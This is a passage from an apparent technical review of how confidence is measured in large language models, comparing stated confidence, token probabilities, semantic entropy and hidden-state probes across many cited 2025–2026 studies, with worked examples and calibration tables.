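This works only if the model responds to the stakes, and many do not. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that models answered almost every question whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67 under penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold for answering is at least 0.91. Its decisions matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Applying the rule externally to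 its stated confidence would have cut its average loss, scaled for the size of the penalty, from 0.54 to 0.09. Explicitly telling it to use its confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

A bet thus measures both a model's confidence and its willingness to pass. The models in this test date from 2025, and the problem may be smaller in stronger ones, because GPT-5.6 Terra treated equivalent decisions very consistently in Smolin and Wilder's experiments. If the prompt states the threshold ("answer only if you are more than 67% sure"), the model doesn't have to calculate it.

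Numerical ratings may also partly reflect whether the model will commit to its answer or abstain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) collected ratings on a ten-label scale and a 0–100 scale, then let the model choose between the two. The ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

### One prompt or two

A single prompt can ask the model for its answer and its confidence in the same reply. The confidence then refers to the answer the model just gave, but asking for it can change that answer. Kim and Kang asked models for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", and separately asked the same models for only a short guess. The two answers differed, at least in wording, on about 60% of questions. The prompts also specified different output formats, which may have caused some of the differences.

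With two prompts, the researcher first collects the answer and then asks the model how confident it is in that answer. The answer stays fixed, so the researcher can try several ways of asking for confidence. However, the model is now rating text supplied in the second prompt, and its presentation affects the rating. Kim and Kang cite Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), who found that chat models are more confident in their own answer than in the same answer attributed to the user.

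### Reasoning before the report

Stated confidence is usually more informative when the model reasons first. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned. They cut the reasoning off at a limit and added the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop early. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.56 with no reasoning, 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning, and up to 0.88 with more.

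Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, so the model was partly rating better answers. The fact questions separate the effect of better answers from that of better confidence ratings. About 220 tokens of reasoning left accuracy on these questions almost unchanged (51% against 53%) but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy over ten short answers used a similar number of tokens and reached an AUROC of 0.89.

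Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report and has to explore possible answers in writing first. Their main evidence is that GPT-4o-mini, given only the reasoning text, separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence did (0.84 against 0.85). The text therefore contains enough information to produce a confidence of that quality, but the hidden states may have contained such information beforehand. Podolak and Verma did not examine the hidden states, and the score of 0.66 on fact questions is already above chance.

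Across six datasets, Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with versions that do not reason at length. They found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 cases. To see which part of the reasoning mattered, they removed parts of one model's reasoning and asked it again for its answer and confidence. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 70% and 73%.

| Reasoning given to the model | ECE | AUROC |
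|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without detours and revisions | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives and backtracking contributed most, while explicit reflection on confidence contributed little. However, GPT-4.1 did the editing, and the model may react to edited text differently from its own. AUROC can be high even when a model is overconfident. In the row without hedging phrases, the model stated almost only 95% or 65%, which made it overconfident but happened to separate right from wrong answers well.

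Forcing the reasoning models to continue past their normal stopping point did not reliably improve calibration. Ordinary models, which rarely revise their reasoning, were no better calibrated after writing it out. Their calibration did improve when the prompt included three examples of reasoning with alternatives and revisions.

### One reading or an expected value

When a model writes "9" on a scale from 0 to 9, that digit may have had most of the probability or only slightly more than the next one. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 9 has a probability of 0.5, 8 has 0.2 and 5 has 0.3. The most probable reading is 9, but the expected value is 7.6, or 0.84 after dividing by 9. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, built a method called EAGLE on this idea. It shows the model its answer, asks for a rating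 from 0 to 9 and computes

$$C=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{s=0}^{9} s\,w_s $$

Here $w_s$ is the probability of digit $s$. EAGLE averages each digit's logit over the last several layers and then applies softmax to the ten averages. To get a logit from an earlier layer, EAGLE multiplies that layer's hidden state by the matrix that normally follows only the last one. (The paper leaves the score on the 0–9 scale, and the division by 9 puts it on the same scale as the other signals.)

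On TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, using the most probable digit as the confidence score gave an ECE of 0.279. Using the expected value from the last layer alone lowered it to 0.188, and the full method lowered it to 0.017. The model's sampled answers were right about 71% of the time, so a model would get an ECE of roughly 0.279 by rating every answer 9. The full method's AUROC was only 0.615, which suggests that it mostly moved the scores closer to the average accuracy. Asking for a short explanation before the rating raised the full method's ECE from 0.017 to 0.136, so explaining a rating does not have the same effect as reasoning about the question.

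EAGLE combines all three signals, since it prompts the model to state its confidence, uses token probabilities as weights and averages logits that come from hidden states. It may be useful for predicting errors, but it can't serve as the stated confidence in a comparison with the other two signals, because its score is partly computed from them and some of the agreement would come from that overlap. Researchers can get a finer reading from text alone by sampling the rating several times for the same answer and averaging the numbers.

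### Supplying the answer

Stated confidence is supposed to concern whether a claim is true, regardless of who made it or how they worded it. Kim and Kang tested this on five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets. They used their usual prompt, but wrote an answer into the model's reply themselves and let the model add only the probability. They did not tell the model where the answer came from. They used either the dataset's reference answer or a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. If no other model had given a suitable wrong answer, they used the reference answer to an unrelated question.

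As a control, they also put the model's own answer back in. This left 97% of its stated values unchanged, so the procedure itself had little effect. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, they compared the reference form with the first alternative on the list.

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in stated confidence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference form minus another correct form | 5,000 | 0.114 (0.105 to 0.123) |
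| Reference answer minus another model's wrong answer | 12,540 | 0.056 (0.050 to 0.062) |
| Model's own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | 9,359 | 0.044 (0.037 to 0.050) |
| Model's own wrong answer minus reference answer | 9,359 | 0.008 (0.002 to 0.015) |
| Model's own right answer minus a differently worded reference | 2,904 | 0.005 (−0.002 to 0.012) |

Rewording a correct answer therefore moved stated confidence about twice as much as replacing a plausible wrong answer with the right one. The difference in stated confidence between the two correct forms was 0.152 when the strings differed and disappeared when they were identical. It ranged from 0.030 in Llama 3 8B to 0.225 in Qwen3.5-9B. The reference form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases and the alternative form matched it in 18%, so the models may have been rating how familiar the wording was. Like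 a token score, stated confidence depended on the particular string.

Stated confidence was only slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the margin varied. The reference answer got more confidence than the wrong one in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. On TriviaQA the average margin was 0.074, but when Kim and Kang supplied the alternative correct form, the wrong answer got 0.019 more confidence than the correct one. Grading mistakes don't explain the weak result, because the margin was still only 0.083 on the 412 pairs where the benchmark listed the wrong answer as an incorrect option.

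These pairs are harder than average because they exist only where another model gave a different wrong answer. The models' own accuracy was 24% on such questions and 77% on the rest. The margin of 0.056 therefore comes from questions these models mostly can't answer, and it would probably be larger on easier ones. Stated confidence did fall for obviously wrong answers, averaging 0.18 for answers to unrelated questions.

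On questions the model had answered incorrectly, it gave its own wrong answer more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. The prompt never mentioned who wrote the answers, so the model was not necessarily favouring its own. A model that believes a wrong answer will both give it and rate it highly, so it will often confirm the mistake when a second prompt asks it to check its answer.

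### Failures and how to detect them

The most common failure is that scores cluster near the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state close to the maximum more than 90% of the time. A histogram for each model and dataset shows this clustering. It also helps to report the number of distinct values, the share of the most common value and the accuracy at that value. Another check is to compute ECE with both equal-width and equal-size bins. For GPT-5.2 on knowledge questions, Dai and Wang got 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with equal-size bins from the same replies. On the 0–20 scale, the results were 0.054 and 0.048.

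A model may use almost only the labels at the two ends of the scale. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the one base model, which had no chat training, used essentially two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea". At least 99% of its replies were in the requested format, so detecting the problem requires counting the labels used as well as checking that replies are valid. The researchers had decided in advance to require at least three distinct values for each model and dataset, and they excluded this model's labels from the analysis.

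Parsing errors are less visible, because a program can extract a plausible number from the wrong place. Kim and Kang's program looks for a number after the word "Probability" and otherwise takes the first number between 0 and 1 in the reply, which could be part of the answer. The second rule produced 331 of the 19,604 scores, and excluding those scores did not change their main result. When they switched to a 0–100 scale and accepted only labelled numbers, they kept 26% of the replies from Llama 3 8B but at least 99% from every other model. Researchers should report the share of usable replies for each model and dataset, compare the accuracy of the discarded and kept answers, and check a sample of replies by hand.

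A model may also reply on a different scale from the one in the prompt. A reply of "1" means certainty on a 0–1 scale, 10% on a 0–10 scale and 1% on a 0–100 scale. Counting values outside the range finds only some of these cases. On a 0–100 scale, replies between 0 and 1 are worth checking separately, especially if the answers are mostly right. Supplying a few obviously wrong answers, as Kim and Kang did, tests whether low numbers mean low confidence.

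The broadest check is to ask about the same answer again in a second format, in a separate conversation so that the first reply can't influence the second. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) did this with 1,260 pieces of model-written code for predicting risk in child welfare. The models rated their confidence that the code accounted for how interventions affect recorded outcomes, once as a percentage and once as a category. Both formats offered "N/A" for code that didn't attempt this. In 331 cases, about a quarter, the model chose "N/A" for the percentage but gave a confidence category in the other conversation. If stated confidence fails this check, as it did in Ghosh and colleagues' small models, a weak association with a token score or a probe may reflect only the format of the question.

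## Reading the token-level signal

A token score avoids the problems of rating scales because the model doesn't have to state its confidence. The researcher still has to decide which tokens to read, how to combine their probabilities and what text to put before the answer. The choice of preceding text alone can determine whether stated confidence or the token score looks better.

### One answer, several scores

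Suppose a model answers "Leonardo da Vinci" when asked who painted the *Mona Lisa*. Treat each word as one token, and let the three tokens have (invented) probabilities of 0.60, 0.86 and 0.99. "Leonardo" has the lowest because the model could also have begun with "Da" or with another painter. After "Leonardo da", only one continuation is likely. If $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given all the text before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens, the usual scores are:

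| Token score | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t$ | 0.51 |
| Geometric mean (length-normalized likelihood) | $\bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\bigr)^{1/n}$ | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t$ | 0.82 |
| First-token probability | $p_1$ | 0.60 |

Neither mean is the probability of anything the model might write, so there is no particular reason for either to match accuracy. The geometric mean adjusts for length, but predictable words raise it. "Leonardo" alone would score 0.60, while "Leonardo da Vinci" scores 0.80 because "da Vinci" is nearly automatic after "Leonardo".

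If the question comes with lettered options, the answer is a single token. Suppose the model puts 0.80 on "B", the letter for Leonardo, 0.08 on the other three letters together and 0.12 on tokens that aren't options, such as "The". Applying softmax to the logits of the four letters alone is the same as dividing each letter's probability by their total, so "B" gets 0.80/0.88, or 0.91.

P(True) raises the same issue. Suppose the model sees its answer and puts 0.72 on "True", 0.08 on "False" and the rest on other tokens. A researcher could use the 0.72 directly. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, instead use

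$$P(\text{True})=\frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}}+p_{\text{False}}}$$

which gives 0.90. The division can change the ranking of answers as well as the values, because the share that goes to other tokens varies from one question to the next. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tried both versions on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. Dividing by the sum raised the average AUROC from 0.59 to 0.69 and lowered the calibration error (ECE) from 0.34 to 0.21.

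A verdict can also have several spellings. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) therefore add up the probabilities of all tokens that express each verdict. Their certainty score is the absolute difference between the two sums, except that it is 1 when the two most probable tokens express the same verdict. This exception can greatly overstate certainty. If "True" has probability 0.30, "true" 0.25, "False" 0.24 and "false" 0.21, the sums differ by only 0.10, but the score is 1.

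### Separating the wording from the claim

A score computed from the answer's tokens depends on the answer's wording as well as its claim. For example, a model might write "Leonardo da Vinci" with probability 0.51, "Da Vinci" with 0.20, "Leonardo" with 0.08, "Michelangelo" with 0.15 and "Raphael" with 0.06.

Semantic entropy reduces the effect of wording by adding up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. If $C_k$ is a group of answers $s$ with the same meaning and $x$ is the question, then

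$$P(C_k\mid x)=\sum_{s\in C_k}P(s\mid x)$$

These probabilities replace the sample shares $p_k$ in the semantic entropy formula, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. In the example, the entropy is 1.32 over the five strings and 0.64 over the three painters, whose probabilities are 0.79, 0.15 and 0.06. About half of the apparent uncertainty was therefore about the answer's wording.

Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so researchers sample several and use a second model to group those that mean the same. They then estimate each group's probability from the sampled answers' sequence probabilities or from the group's share of the samples. With ten samples, semantic entropy requires ten generations instead of one and up to 45 comparisons between pairs of answers, or 90 if the second model checks whether each answer implies the other. The extra computation may be worthwhile, because according to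 a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level measures did. However, it can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0.

Srey and colleagues try to remove the effect of wording without sampling. They score the same claim twice, once after text that introduces a factual statement and once after text that introduces a false one, and take the difference:

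$$\hat{E}(y)=\log q_{\text{factual}}(y)-\log q_{\text{false}}(y)$$

An unusual name or an awkward phrase should lower both terms about equally, so its effect should largely cancel in the difference. On English statements, this difference had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the claim's plain log-likelihood and 0.74 for the better version of P(True). Averaged over the eight languages, it was no better than P(True) at 0.69. After Srey and colleagues converted it to a probability, it had the lowest average calibration error of the ten methods they tested, at 0.115. But the error was smallest in Hindi and Thai, where the AUROC was only about 0.6, so some of the good calibration may come from scores that stay close to the overall share of true statements.

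### The same answer in different contexts

The text before the answer can matter more than the choice of formula. Comparing different prompts usually can't show this, because a new prompt also changes the answer. Kim and Kang therefore kept the answer fixed. They had each of five open chat models answer questions from four datasets, with 734 to 1,155 questions for each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The model gave its answer and stated confidence in a single reply to a prompt that asked for a guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then placed the same answer after different texts and read the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens. The model generated no new text, so the stated confidence and correctness label also stayed the same.

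| Text before the answer | Mean token score | Token ECE | Token AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved into the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| The original prompt, with "Guess:" in the model's reply | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which was higher than the token AUROC after the bare question but lower than the token AUROC in the original prompt. Which signal appears to rank the same answers better therefore depends on the context in which the token scores are read. Token AUROC was higher in the original prompt than after the bare question in all 20 combinations. Because AUROC depends only on order, the context must have changed how the answers ranked as well as the general level of the scores.

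Average ECE barely changed because large increases and decreases cancelled out. After the bare question, the mean token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, but in the original prompt it was above accuracy in all 20. The higher scores were therefore closer to accuracy mainly when models were mostly right. The original prompt gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with lower accuracy.

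Kim and Kang define the gap as the difference between the two signals on a given metric. With the bare question, the ECE gap averaged 0.304 in absolute value, and switching to the original prompt moved it by 0.287 on average. The AUROC gap averaged 0.145 and moved by 0.189. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 19 of the 20 combinations for ECE and in 17 for AUROC. The switch reversed which signal scored better in 8 combinations for ECE and 13 for AUROC, though in 5 of those 13 the intervals were too wide to be sure.

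To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, Kim and Kang built it up in steps and scored the same answers at each step. Each cell below gives the token AUROC and then the mean token score.

| Prompt | Reply begins "Answer:" | Reply begins "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 (0.185) | 0.611 (0.229) |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 (0.562) | 0.719 (0.582) |
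| Original prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 (0.608) | 0.759 (0.663) |
| Full original prompt | 0.709 (0.612) | 0.757 (0.732) |

The instruction to give only a short guess made the largest difference. Asking for a probability hardly changed the ranking when the reply began with "Guess:", though it raised the scores. The short-guess instruction probably matters because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a two-word reply starts with a low probability whether or not it is right. Once the prompt asks for a short answer, more of the remaining uncertainty is about the answer itself. In versions of the models without chat training, the ECE gap moved by only 0.140 and token AUROC rose in 9 of 20 combinations, which fits this explanation. However, three of those five models mostly ignored the requested format, and Kim and Kang had to discard most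 of their replies.

Describing a baseline only as "a prompt that doesn't ask for confidence" is thus too vague. When Kim and Kang started from the short-guess instruction instead of the bare question, switching to the original prompt moved the gap by only 0.113 for ECE and 0.050 for AUROC, and no flip was distinguishable from noise. The effect persisted in four larger models, including one with 72 billion parameters, and the gap moved by at least as much as in the main experiment.

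The effect was much weaker when the models chose from lettered options and replied with a letter. The ECE gap changed by 0.071 on average, or 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B, the one model with a large change. The AUROC gap changed by 0.043, and the signal with the better AUROC never changed. Both multiple-choice prompts required a single-letter answer, so both fixed its length.

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for anyone who compares the two signals.

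| What to report | What they found |
|---|---|
| The prompt and settings that produced the answer | In the original prompt, answers generated there scored 0.187 higher than answers generated under the short-guess instruction. After the bare question, the two sets differed by 0.008. |
| Whether the token score and label use the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead raised token AUROC in every context, which made the token score look better than it was. |
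| The full text before the scored answer, including the chat template | The ECE gap moved by 0.287. |
| How token probabilities are combined | First-token probability instead of the geometric mean moved the ECE gap by 0.05 to 0.06. |
| The grading rule and answer format | Exact match moved the ECE gap by 0.181 with the bare question and 0.005 with the original prompt. |
| A ranking metric beside ECE | Which context had the better ECE depended on the model's accuracy. |
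| The method of estimating ECE | Other estimators moved the gap by at most 0.027 on average. |
| Paired intervals for the gap | Five of the 13 flips under AUROC could have been noise. |
| The source and exact wording of any supplied answer | Stated confidence changed with the wording of a correct answer. |

Published comparisons don't share a convention for the scoring context. Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 studies and found that 11 stated the context. Six of those used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and five used one that did. The studies were not a random sample, but differences between their results may reflect the context as much as the signal.

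No context is neutral, so the choice of context should depend on how the token score will be used. If a system will score its own answers, it makes sense to read the token score in the prompt that produced them. The same applies when comparing the score with a confidence stated in that prompt. A threshold or calibration curve also has to come from the context in which it will be used. When Kim and Kang fitted a flexible calibration curve in one context and applied it in the other, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness was 0.12 to 0.15 higher than the 0.17 to 0.20 they got with a curve fitted in the context where it was applied.

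### After a long reasoning trace

Those models answered immediately. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens first, and the token score of its final answer then depends on everything it has written. If $q$ is the question, $r$ a reasoning trace and $a$ an answer,

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r)$$

The token score measures only the last factor, for the one trace the model wrote. Suppose 70% of a model's traces conclude that the answer is 12 and 30% that it is 15, and that after each trace the model gives that trace's conclusion a probability of 0.99. The token score is then 0.99 in every run, including those that end in 15, because it leaves out the uncertainty about which trace the model will write, which is nearly all of the uncertainty in this example.

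Ma and colleagues found much the same. On three sets of maths problems, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode got 95.8%, 81.0% and 97.2% right. The calibration errors of its answer-token score were 0.042, 0.190 and 0.028, which equal its error rates, as they would if the score were essentially 1 on every problem. The calibration errors of P(True) were only slightly lower, at 0.035, 0.183 and 0.020.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) gives more direct evidence, from models that take images as well as text. On 200 visual maths problems, the researchers asked a model to reason and answer, then to reason further and answer again with its earlier text still in context. The log-probabilities were clearly below zero for the first answers but close to zero after one more round, which means probabilities close to 1. On another dataset, wrong answers also tended to score higher when the reasoning had mentioned them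 more often.

For this reason some researchers use token probabilities from the whole trace. Ma and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all generated tokens, including the reasoning. Across five models and three datasets, the arithmetic mean over the full response always had a lower ECE than the mean over the answer alone. During one model's responses, the running average tended to rise when the final answer was right and fall when it was wrong. But the level of such an average is a poor indicator of accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reported errors imply a mean score of roughly 0.8 both on a dataset where it got 82% right and on one where it got 35% right. The ECE was 0.053 on the easier dataset and 0.457 on the harder one.

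A method called DeepConf looks for weak stretches instead. It computes a confidence for each token from the probabilities of the $k$ most likely candidates at that position:

$$c_t=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_t^{(j)}$$

$c_t$ rises when some of the probabilities are tiny, because that happens when one candidate has almost all of the probability. With two candidates at 0.99 and 0.01, $c_t$ is 2.31, and with both at 0.5 it is 0.69. DeepConf averages $c_t$ over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average as the score for the trace. This score can rank traces, but it isn't a probability, so it can't be compared directly with a stated confidence of 80%.

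In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) found that this score mostly measures trace length. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 16 traces for each of 500 maths problems, and Mallappa compared right and wrong traces for the same problem.

| Way of ranking traces | AUROC, competition maths | AUROC, grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window average (DeepConf) | 0.585 | 0.625 |
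| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window average, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Confidence drifts slowly over a trace, so a longer trace has more chances to drift low. As single traces on the competition problems grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, their lowest window average fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same traces, which removes the drift but keeps the values, the lowest average fell by only 0.15. After the correction for length, rapid token-to-token fluctuation in confidence still carried some information about errors, but not enough to improve on length alone. These results come from one small model on two datasets, and larger models may behave differently. Because trace length is easy to measure, any score computed from a whole trace should have to predict errors better than length does.

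The same test applies to other methods. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses only the least probable 10% of tokens, on the grounds that most tokens in a trace are generic. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses only the sequence of DeepConf-style values, without the question or the text, to predict whether the final answer is correct. That sequence also reveals the trace's length unless the researcher removes that information. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a method that divides the trace into steps and passes token probabilities from step to step, using hidden states to determine which parts of neighbouring steps are linked. Because the resulting score also depends on hidden states, it isn't a clean token score to compare with a probe.

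### When the provider returns no probabilities

None of these readings are possible with many of the strongest models. As of November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only with reasoning turned off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, so their log-probabilities aren't available. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, so developers can get log-probabilities for their direct answers but not for their reasoned ones.

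Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but it ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty in the response (Anthropic, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*). The interface raises no error, so a program has to check for the empty field itself. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reported that log-probabilities worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with newer models, and a reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that Gemini 3 models no longer return them.

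Researchers can still measure stated confidence, sampling agreement and the version of semantic entropy that counts samples. They can also estimate P(True) by repeatedly asking for a true-or-false verdict and calculating the share that are "true". The main drawback is imprecision. If the true probability is 0.8, an estimate from 20 samples has a standard error of 0.09, and reducing that to 0.04 requires about 100 samples. Probabilities near 1 are especially hard to tell apart, because an answer with a probability of 0.99 will appear in all 20 samples 82% of the time.

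Sampling reproduces the model's own probabilities only at a temperature of 1. Anthropic's interface suits this purpose because it rejects temperatures below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models, but it returns only one answer per request. When reasoning is on, each sample also contains a new reasoning trace $r$, so the share of samples that give an answer estimates $P(a\mid q)$, not the $P(a\mid q,r)$ that a token score gives. A stated confidence of 0.95 can match one of these and disagree with the other.

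## Reading the hidden-state signal with a probe

Researchers must train a probe on examples before it can turn a hidden state into a confidence value. They also need access to the activations, so they can use this signal only with models they can run themselves.

### Building a probe

The first decision is which token's hidden state to read. The state at the end of the prompt is the same in every run on a question, so it can contain information about the question but not about the particular answer. A state taken after the reasoning or the answer can also reflect what the model wrote. Some probes combine the states of many tokens. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tried averaging the states, weighting some tokens more than others, and measuring how features of the states vary together across tokens.

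The best layer to probe tends to be somewhat past the middle of the model. Sarfati and colleagues got the best rankings from layers 19 to 24 of a 36-layer model. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, got their best results about 60% to 65% of the way through two other models.

The researcher then runs the model and saves the chosen states. Mistakes in this step are easy to miss. An early version of Ghosh and colleagues' program kept recording after the model had started to answer, so states that should have come from the prompt alone included output tokens. They fixed the bug and added a test for it.

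The next step is to fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in the logistic formula $\hat p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ was right and 0 if it was wrong. The fitting procedure looks for the values that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\ln\hat p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\bigr]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, 1.2 and −0.5, and the probe has weights of 1.5 and 0.8 and a constant $b$ of −0.4. The weighted sum, including $b$, is 1.0, so the probe predicts a probability of 0.73 that the answer is right. The loss is 0.31 if the answer was right and 1.31 if it was wrong.

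The last term, known as regularization, penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with more weights than training examples can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) used only about 970 training examples at a time, so it also compressed each state to 128 numbers, using the directions in which the states varied most. More flexible probes did worse with so little data. On factual questions, a small neural network had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.331, compared with 0.104 for the logistic probe. For targets that take any value between 0 and 1, researchers often use ridge regression, which drops $\sigma$ and minimizes the squared error plus the same kind of penalty.

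Researchers should choose the layer and the penalty on validation questions, fit any scaling or compression on the training questions only, and use the test questions once, at the end. Kale chose the layer with the lowest validation ECE. This is risky because a probe that has learned only the average accuracy also has a low ECE. Sarfati and colleagues make this point and recommend the Brier score, which also rewards discrimination. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

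### The target decides what the probe measures

The model in this example answers "Canberra", in one wording or another, 65 times out of 100 and "Sydney" 35 times. In one run it writes "Sydney" and states a confidence of 0.8. A researcher could train a probe on the hidden state from that run to predict any of four targets.

| Target | Value for this run | What the probe learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
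| Correctness | 0 | Whether this answer is right |
| Share of correct samples | 0.65 | How often the model gets this question right |
| Sampling agreement | 0.35 | How often the model gives this answer |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | What number the model will state |

Researchers have used all four, or close variants. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) trained probes to predict the share of sampled answers that were correct, and reported Brier scores from 0.157 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. Ghosh and colleagues' probe predicted whether ten sampled answers would have above-median semantic entropy. Kumaran and colleagues trained two probes on the same states, a logistic one for correctness and a ridge regression for stated confidence.

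The token position also limits what a probe can learn from its training target. For a given question, the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same in every run, so a probe trained there on correctness can at best estimate how often the model gets the question right. That estimate is P(I know), even though each training label records whether a single answer was correct.

If a probe is trained to predict another signal, later agreement between the two is partly circular. A probe trained on stated confidence will match stated confidence wherever the fit is good, even if neither is related to whether the answer is correct. Some of the match between Ghosh and colleagues' probe and sampling agreement likewise comes from the training target. The probe's agreement with stated confidence does not have this problem.

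Training a probe to predict correctness avoids the circularity, but the result depends on the grading rule. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions to logical arguments. Grading by keywords counted 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, while two language-model judges applying a strict standard accepted 5.5%. Keyword matches depend partly on an answer's wording, so a probe can predict them from any hidden-state feature that reflects that wording. This false signal carried over even to arguments the probe had not seen.

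### A trained signal against untrained ones

Comparing a probe with stated confidence usually means comparing a fitted predictor with an unadjusted number. This difference matters in the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues, which used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. The model reads retrieved articles, reasons, and then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the answer was correct, using one forecast for each of about 52,000 questions, and tested them on ten forecasts for each of 302 new questions.

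The probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. Both had an AUROC of 0.76, so the probe was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. The stated confidence was too high. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. The probe was trained on the outcomes of thousands of forecasts, while the stated confidence had not been adjusted to match outcomes. A curve fitted on the same training forecasts to lower the high stated values would probably close much of the gap in ECE.

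Some of the probe's lead carried over to new sources. Its ECE was 0.064 against 0.089 on sports questions, and 0.140 against 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage. Sarfati and colleagues selected the probe from 756 combinations of layer, position and pooling method that they had scored on the main test set, so the main result may be slightly inflated.

They avoided this problem in a second experiment with two general-purpose models, where they made all choices on separate validation questions.

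| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

The probes also ranked the forecasts better here. Sarfati and colleagues had cut the text off before the final answer, but the remaining reasoning sometimes contained a draft answer or a probability. When they kept only forecasts whose reasoning contained neither, the probes' AUROC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the interval (−0.006 to 0.111) included zero.

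The simplest remedy for the unfairness is to calibrate every signal on the same training split. A common method is Platt scaling, which is a logistic probe with a single input. If $s$ is the raw signal, the calibrated value is

$$\hat p=\sigma(a s+c)$$

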